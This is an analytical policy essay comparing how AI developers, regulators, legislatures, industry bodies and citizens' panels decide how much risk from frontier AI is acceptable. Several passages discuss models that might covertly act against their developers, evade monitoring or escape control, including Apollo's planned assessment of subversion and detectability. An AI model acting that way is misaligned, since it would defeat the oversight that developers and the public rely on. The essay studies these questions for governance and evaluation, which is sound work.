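At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and company leaders decide on them. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but the document does not define those levels. To decide, the company reviews its risk tiers and adds a safety margin. The tiers describe what a model can do, such as giving novices meaningful help with a known biological threat. They indicate how dangerous a model could be, but don't specify how much risk is acceptable.

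OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of the framework's four risks, all except manipulation. Suppose the advisory group estimates a 1 in 2,000 chance per year that a model will contribute to an attack with more than 50 deaths. Its members would have no stated limit to compare this figure with, so they could follow the framework exactly and still disagree about whether to recommend release. The leadership could then decide either way without contradicting the framework.

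OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reason would no longer hold, a practice that would improve almost any panel's work. If the reason is that a filter blocks dangerous requests, for example, one such condition would be a reliable way around the filter. Writing this down makes it harder to keep a model on the market out of habit after the reason no longer holds. OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments when it launches a model, but it does not specifically promise to publish this justification.

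Outside experts have a much weaker position. OpenAI "may" ask them to test a model, stress-test its safeguards, or give independent opinions that help the advisory group assess "the safety of a proposed deployment". Giving such an opinion probably requires judging what risk is acceptable as well as how large it is. But the framework doesn't require OpenAI to ask for an opinion, publish it or reply to it.

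In December 2025 OpenAI announced another advisory body, the Frontier Risk Council. It was to begin with experienced cyber defenders, who would advise on the boundary between useful capability and potential misuse. That boundary is only partly technical. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Security professionals can estimate how much it helps each group, but someone still has to decide how much help to attackers is acceptable in return for the help to defenders. A council of defenders might well accept more help to attackers than the owners of badly maintained systems would. The Frontier Governance Framework's chapter on external experts, which OpenAI published five months later, does not mention the council.

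Google DeepMind also keeps the decision inside the company. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, since revised, requires a safety case for a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds, meaning a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is low enough. Before general release, a corporate governance body decides whether the argument is adequate, and the framework names several internal councils that could do this. "Adequate" is as open to interpretation here as "acceptable" is at OpenAI.

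### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states the value judgement more openly. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures by itself, because the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on. This argument combines a prediction about competitors with the moral view that a company may impose a risk on the public if others would impose a worse one anyway.

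Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, written by its own experts, every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the company's scaling policy, then make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company should do. The report must explain whether, and if so why, the models' benefits justify their risks. Readers can therefore see who made this value judgement and the reasons they gave.

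One Anthropic officer interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and approves decisions under it, which is a lot of discretion for one employee. Anthropic commissions an outside review roughly once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but the reviewer does not assess whether the decisions were good.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors, normally learn of a decision after the two officers have made it. But both must approve a report in advance if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models pose anyway. That kind of argument deserves an extra check. If each of ten developers added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, each could truthfully say that 90% of the danger would remain if it stopped, while together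 they would impose a risk of about 1% a year. Anthropic partly guarded against this in its February 2026 report by also assessing the risk that would result if every developer had models and practices like its own.

Anthropic's rules for risk reports don't set a level of risk at which the company must stop. It commits to delay only when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

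Anthropic must get an outside review only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the public report "significantly redacted", according to the research institute GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar. Anthropic decides whether a model meets it, so the company can postpone the obligation by concluding that its models are not there yet. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy shows that, since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review and approve the reviewers. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not use that power for the August report.

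Under the policy, reviewers and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and their organisations should not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic for their income. Anthropic asks reviewers whether the report contains enough information and sound reasoning, whether they disagree with any key claim, and how the company could reduce the risk further. It also expects them to comment on the overall level of risk. It does not ask whether the benefits justify that risk, but a reviewer could treat that justification as a key claim and dispute it. Anthropic does not restrict what reviewers may publish, except to protect confidential information.

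### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed parts of two Risk Reports. Both reviews covered the risk that AI systems could automate research, which might speed up the development of weapons or of AI itself beyond anyone's ability to manage it. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of such a catastrophe from the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

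Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five employees initially gave an answer other than the most reassuring one. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never answered the question directly. METR raised this in its original review and left it out of an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR also pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard.

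The survey's most reassuring answer was "Unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. That answer is enough only for readers who think a false alarm is at least as bad as a miss. Readers who think a miss is much worse need to know whether the probability is far below 50%, and the answers don't show this. The answer options therefore set a lenient standard of evidence, though whoever wrote them probably didn't intend to take a moral position. METR recommended adding an option for probabilities below 1%, or allowing any percentage as an answer. Either change would let readers apply their own standard.

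METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. This is reasonable evidence about the risk, but much of it did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so a panel advising before release could not have used it. METR's review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion more strongly than the decision Anthropic made at the time.

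Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this review. It did not, and it made no redactions, but METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August, raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible, since an early warning is only useful if it comes while the risk is still low.

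### Conclusions without the evidence

On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a longer study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, based on internal data and staff interviews. METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

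Readers get METR's conclusion but cannot examine most of the evidence, so they cannot apply a stricter standard of their own, which is nearly the opposite of what Jeffrey recommended. METR also says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent group might have read it differently.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged the drawback of the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. Both reasons may be sound, but outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction served the public and how much served Anthropic. McCandlish also said METR's study was separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised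 to admit.

The study soon led to a dispute about whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own capability thresholds. The company considers that threshold met if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration". For the second test, three things must be true:

- Progress in AI capabilities is at least twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, or Anthropic expects it to be.
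- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to accelerate progress even more.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic notes that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

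In the filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's published report that the company had already met it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving her own opinion. She took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.

The wording of the threshold leaves room for both views. Many people would call an explanation plausible if they gave it a 30% chance of being right, so Anthropic has set itself a low standard of evidence about the cause. But someone also has to choose the baseline and decide when a few fast months count as a trend. A model that crosses this threshold counts as highly capable, and Anthropic would then have to submit any significantly redacted report to outside review.

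The factor of two in Anthropic's threshold is a choice, and OpenAI chose differently. OpenAI sets its Critical threshold for self-improvement at either a superhuman AI researcher or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose research had sped up threefold could therefore be above Anthropic's threshold and well below OpenAI's. The two figures are not exactly comparable because their baselines differ, but research on AI progress alone could not show whether stronger precautions should begin at a twofold or a fivefold speedup.

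### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer, with access to internal models and records. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded assessors and give them the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table summarises their tasks, based on that announcement and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes much of OpenAI's announcement.

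| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing tests missed | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
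| Transluce | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they leave out | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers who work at OpenAI with Goodfire's own software |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has agreed in principle to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but the two organizations have not yet agreed on the assessment's scope.

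Apollo's task is the most precisely defined. It will assess four claims about subversion, which here means covert action against the developer's intentions:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for it.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These are all factual claims, and none requires an opinion about how much subversion is tolerable. But how much searching justifies a "no" depends on how bad it would be to miss something. Suppose models attempt subversion in one of every 100,000 internal sessions, and Apollo checks 50,000 sessions at random and recognises every attempt it sees. It would still have about a 61% chance of finding none, and would have to check about 300,000 sessions to reduce that chance to 5%. If there were 10 million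 sessions in total, they would include about 100 attempts, and Apollo could easily check 50,000 sessions without seeing any of them.

In practice Apollo won't recognise every attempt, so its finding about internal use can be no more reliable than its finding about detection. The volume of material creates another weakness. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR and one from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents they considered less reliable than human researchers.

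Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions limit what readers can assess. The rules for conversations with employees are stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored a warning, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

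Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, controls the text of its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the models outsiders know least about. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's management, will receive the complete findings, including those withheld from the public. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI and will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

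Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of its findings. This may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent view.

### The dispute over access

Critics say that these arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem to be free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI approves the members of many of the research teams. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral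 source, but Transluce's published terms confirm that OpenAI reviews and approves Transluce's embedded staff.

Thezvi reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the programme as a retreat from the pledge. All three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside assessors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why they had to when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Thezvi says that OpenAI ostensibly dismissed the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees may now hesitate to speak frankly to assessors.

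OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with these assessors, said they were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI's reply is a better defence of the programme's usefulness than of the claim that it fulfils Altman's pledge. Limited access may be enough for a well-defined technical question, since an assessor can find out whether a set of tests covers deception without reading Slack.

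Limited access is a more serious problem when nobody yet knows what to ask. Von Arx said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, which makes them especially useful to an assessor looking for unanticipated dangers. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". METR can set its own priorities within the single training run it will examine, but OpenAI had to agree to the choice of run, and the most alarming evidence could be elsewhere.

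According to thezvi, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An auditor would normally start with that question, which requires less judgement about values than almost any other part of a threshold decision.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this was one of seven principles for outside assessors that the company published in September. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit. It is less justified when assessors find that a company misjudged a risk it has already taken, because the public has an interest in knowing about the misjudgement even if the company has since corrected it.

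### The White House accord

OpenAI has described the programme as support for a different commitment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying it had "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls" under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This standard is easier to meet than employee-like access, because a company can have its controls independently assessed without opening its internal messages to anyone.

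Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

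An auditor can usefully check safety controls without judging what risk is acceptable. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors. The Next Web reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. An auditor who only checked whether the filters were on could have found it much sooner.

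A control can work as its developer describes and still leave too much risk. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, as the company claims. If users make 200 such requests a year, two will get through, and if they make 200,000, 2,000 will. The auditor can confirm the 99% in both cases, but would need a limit on the remaining risk to call the filter sufficient. OpenAI's description of its commitment mentions assessments of controls, but not how much risk the controls may leave. If OpenAI sets that limit itself, the auditor will be checking the company's performance against the company's own tolerance for risk.

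The accord does not protect a developer from the law. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week the company announced its assessors. The state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. A court may therefore examine decisions that OpenAI's internal advisers and leadership made in private.

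### Who accepts the risk

The next table shows who makes the value judgement in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the facts | Who accepts the risk | How openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's frameworks | Staff, and outside experts when OpenAI asks them | Company leadership, with oversight by a board committee | The company documents its reasons but states no numerical limit |
| Google DeepMind's framework (February 2025) | Staff | Internal governance bodies | They judge whether a safety case is "adequate" |
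| Anthropic's policy | Staff, with outside review of some reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes the board and the trust | The company publishes its reasons but states no numerical limit |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | The assessors, within a scope agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI | The published tasks concern models, tests and monitoring, not acceptable risk |
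| White House accord | The company and its external auditor | Apparently the company | OpenAI mentions only an assessment of its controls |

Anthropic's reviewers have the most freedom to say that a risk is too high. So far METR has called the risks it reviewed "low" or "very low", which does not mean they are acceptable. A 1% chance of a catastrophe might be low compared with what people feared but still far more than they would accept. METR graded Anthropic's main claims on whether the information was adequate, the reasoning was rigorous and METR agreed. It did not separately grade whether the benefits justified the risk.

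At OpenAI, outside testers have usually had a narrower job. OpenAI describes their work as producing "a claim or assessment" about a particular capability, and Apollo's four claims continue that approach. If Apollo found all four false, it could report that without saying that OpenAI should stop, though most readers would draw that conclusion. A mixed result would be harder to use. If Apollo found that training had slightly encouraged subversion but that monitors would probably catch it, readers would need to know how much remaining risk OpenAI considers acceptable, and the company has not said.

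Anthropic says in its own policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties, rather than developers, to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. None of the assessors or reviewers now working with Anthropic and OpenAI has the power to make those decisions.

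## Who should set the acceptable level of risk?

If developers should not decide for themselves how much risk the public must bear, and expert panels keep to technical questions, someone else has to choose. Each of the six obvious candidates has at least one serious weakness.

| Candidate | Mandate | Competence | Speed | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Strongest, since voters can remove it | Depends on advice | Slow | Lobbying, and fear of blame |
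| Regulator | Delegated by the legislature | Good if it can hire specialists | Years for a rule, days for an order | May grow close to the industry |
| Industry standards body | None, unless a law grants one | High | Fairly fast | Its members pay for it and must obey it |
| Company board | Covers only the company | High for its own models | Fastest | Direct financial interest |
| Citizens' forum | Some moral weight, no authority | Good on values, needs briefing on facts | Weeks or months | Low, though organisers frame the question |
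| Expert panel | None | High on facts, ordinary on values | Days or weeks | Members may depend on developers for work |

Slow bodies are better candidates than they look, provided they set a limit before any model approaches it.

### What experts want

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how much they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Five of the statements were about who should set thresholds.

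| Who should set thresholds? | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |

The score for companies alone was the lowest of the 98 statements. The experts were less clear about who should decide instead. The stakeholder panels would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected, so an expert could support them without saying who should prevail when the members disagree. The score near zero for governments and companies together is also ambiguous, because it could reflect neutral answers or strong agreement and disagreement that averaged out.

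The experts were also unsure what a threshold should look like. When asked whether thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers, 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed. When asked whether there should be two risk limits, one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risk, 23.6% were neutral and 9.3% did not know. One of the most divisive questions was whether capability thresholds should determine when a company pauses development, and 21.7% were neutral on it.

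There was mild support for basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). Starr's method of looking at the risks people accept in everyday life averaged −0.02.

People from the private sector averaged −0.08 on deriving capability thresholds from a stated level of acceptable risk, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. The gap may reflect honest doubts about risk estimates, but this method is also the one that would force a company to say how much risk it accepts.

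Schuett and colleagues describe their results as "suggestive rather than authoritative". The sample was not random, and about 61% of those who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. Only 126 to 128 people answered each question about who should set thresholds. Many respondents are also the kind of people who would sit on a panel. They rated input from academic and research institutions highest (1.43) and input from the public lowest (0.66), roughly as one would expect from experts. The survey also grouped limits on computation, capability and risk together as "thresholds", although someone might want companies to help define a dangerous capability but not to decide how many deaths are tolerable.

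### A regulator that stated a number

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published safety goals for reactors. Its five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, decided that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to an average nearby person's existing risk of sudden accidental death. For people in the wider area, the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying from cancer.

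At the time, accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer about 2 in 1,000. The goals were 0.1% of those rates, or yearly risks of about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000. The commissioners chose 0.1% by judgement rather than calculation, to express their view that a plant should not significantly increase its neighbours' risk of death.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress established in 1957, reviews reactor safety for the NRC. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, it helped start the process by urging the commissioners to consider numerical goals. The following year it published trial numbers for discussion, which gave extra weight to accidents that would kill many people at once. The NRC then held workshops, invited public comment on a draft and tried out a revised version before adopting the final goals, which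 do not include the extra weight.

The committee went beyond technical questions by telling the commissioners that they needed a number and giving them an example. But the commissioners made the choice, and they departed from the committee's advice. They also restricted NRC staff to using the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough, not as a test for licensing individual reactors.

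The same number would not work well for AI, because AI could endanger a whole country, not only the people living near a plant. If each of 340 million Americans faced a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million, the expected toll would be 170 deaths a year. That limit would allow, for example, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an attack that killed 1.7 million people. Someone could consider the risk to each person trivial but the risk to the country intolerable, so the committee's idea of giving extra weight to large accidents may suit AI better than it suited reactors.

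The main objection to leaving such choices to a regulator is that it is unelected and the industry may come to influence it. A legislature can reduce both problems by defining the regulator's task, requiring it to publish its reasons and letting people challenge them in court. The ozone cases show that courts will sometimes send a limit back when an agency has not explained it. These measures do little about delay, though. The final goals came seven years after the committee's first request, and AI can change a lot in that time. Seven years before late 2026, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-3.

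Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that the Australian government announced plans on 10 November for binding rules and a new regulator to enforce them. The AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The announcement sets no thresholds and leaves the details to consultation and drafting, so Parliament could still name who will choose the acceptable level of risk before any particular model is in dispute.

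### Legislatures tend to set half of the limit

A legislature has a stronger mandate to set the acceptable level of risk than any other candidate. But when legislators write AI laws, they tend to specify how much harm is too much and leave the probability vague. California did this in SB 53, and a draft federal bill from Anthropic would do much the same. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites a Politico report, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

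Suppose independent evaluators put the chance of such an attack within a year at 2%. The draft, as reported, does not specify whether that is "imminent". The evaluators would decide first, because they must report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Congress would have set how severe the harm must be, but the evaluators (whom the developer may pay), then officials, then a judge would decide how likely it must be, perhaps differently each time.

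Another concern is that the bill came from a company, which has an obvious interest in a law that lets the government act only against imminent disasters. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

Legislatures are also slow. Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits or tests before release, but none has become law. Legislators could reply that they don't have to revise a number every time a model improves. They can decide once which harms count, who sets the probability and how that choice can be challenged, and leave the rest to a regulator.

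A government can act quickly without stating how much risk it accepts, but people will have trouble judging whether it acted well. In June 2026 US officials ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, after reports that someone had bypassed a safeguard. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the order and how anyone could review it. A published limit would have given reviewers something to compare the evidence with.

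A national mandate also applies only within a country's borders, while the harm from a model may spread beyond them. In November six governments and ten AI companies signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which states that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks". The governments of the United States and China have not signed. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the signatories promise disclosure, common technical standards, some independent testing and the ability to shut systems down. Those promises don't set an acceptable level of risk. Sharing responsibility for managing risks is reasonable, but it also makes it easy for each signatory to leave that decision to the others.

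### The EU lets developers propose the criteria

Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, developers define acceptable risk themselves, even though the EU has a law, a regulator and a scientific panel. Companies can follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Commitment 4, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria" and to using those criteria to decide whether to proceed with a model.

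Measure 4.1 requires a company to define measurable tiers, based on what a model can do, for each of the Code's four main risks. These must include at least one tier that its model has not reached. The company must also describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, add a safety margin, and justify why this process ensures that the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

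The Code therefore makes companies explain their choice but sets no risk level to check the explanation against. One developer could design its tiers to keep the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack below 1 in 1,000, another could aim for 1 in 100,000, and both could complete every step. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), companies will often have to adopt at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This should improve how both developers measure and reduce the danger, but one could still tolerate a hundred times as much risk as the other.

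The European Commission had appointed independent AI experts to lead the drafting, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts designed the procedure and let companies set the acceptable level of risk, which is nearly the reverse of what happened at the NRC. There are good arguments for their approach, since nobody could have defended a single number in 2025 and developers know the most about their own models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's risk management process far more demanding than current industry practice, and companies must go through it before each major deployment decision.

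The AI Office can also dispute a company's reasons. But if it rejects one justification and accepts another, it has begun to set the limit itself, case by case. Publishing the level it has in mind would be fairer to developers and clearer to the public. The AI Office could first ask its Scientific Panel what each possible level would mean in practice.

Many of the same arguments apply to a company's board. A board can act within hours and knows things that outsiders don't, but it would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe while its company kept most of the profit from a release. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own trade body, does not claim the whole decision for them. It writes that setting risk thresholds involves "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs" and calls for a multilateral discussion among "stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle". The same brief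 gives developers, deployers and regulators as examples of actors in that lifecycle, so it is unclear whether the discussion would include people who never use AI but could catch an engineered virus.

### An industry standards body

Since mid-2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been discussing an organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices US brokerage firms. As the Cato Institute describes the model, people from the industry write the rules, inspect firms and punish offenders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, reviews the rules and keeps authority over the most important decisions.

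Thomas (2026) proposed a version for AI in April and recounts that Google adopted the idea in June. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own proposal in July. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their models to a review body up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the leading labs would pay for the body, but its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. If reviewers found major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). To use that power, it would have to decide which risks are major, so it would be setting an acceptable level of risk whether or not it published one.

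By September the plan no longer included federal oversight. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said that the companies meant to go ahead on their own and launch the body by early 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the earlier plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

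*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of The Information's reporting, lists four tasks the body would take on: supporting outside testing before release, writing rules for reporting incidents, certifying auditors, and specifying how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. The first three are largely technical or procedural, but the fourth could involve acceptable risk, because those commitments include the Seoul promise to state thresholds for intolerable risk.

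The new body would also decide which models need evaluation. The companies don't expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round, though models that reach the relevant capabilities could come under the standards later. Some people in the industry fear that the standards could keep competitors out. A limit set by three companies could therefore be too loose to protect the public and still unfair to their rivals.

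Supporters of self-regulation have answers to the charge of conflicts of interest. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that a formal process with a role for government would be an improvement. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) acknowledges the complaint that self-regulators are unaccountable private bodies, but points out that AI changes faster than federal agencies can write rules. The first answer depends on government having a role, which the September plan leaves out. Lawfare draws a similar distinction, saying that the existing Frontier Model Forum lacks the legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight of a true self-regulator.

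Without legal powers, the new industry body might struggle to enforce any limit. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and mentions compulsory repairs and a clear division of responsibilities. The body could still do valuable work by turning a public limit into standard tests, which would use its expertise without letting it decide how much risk is acceptable.

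### Asking the public

Britain has tried asking ordinary people about a similar choice. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses which treatments the health service should pay for, and in 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. NICE chose them to reflect the population and excluded people who worked in the health service or for drug companies. At each meeting, the members spent two or three days questioning experts and debating one issue, then reported to NICE.

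NICE asked the council about principles, such as whether a patient's age should affect a decision, rather than about particular drugs. It normally considered a treatment good value if it cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of healthy life. In 2008 it asked the council when to accept a higher cost, so the members were advising on exceptions to a threshold that NICE had already chosen.

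The council's reports helped shape *Social Value Judgements*, which guided NICE's expert committees, but NICE did not always agree with the council. Most members favoured a "rule of rescue", under which the health service would sometimes spend unusually large sums on people in immediate danger of death. NICE declined to adopt it because the money would come from the care of other, unidentified patients. The public could see what the council wanted and why NICE refused, which they usually cannot when officials make such choices alone.

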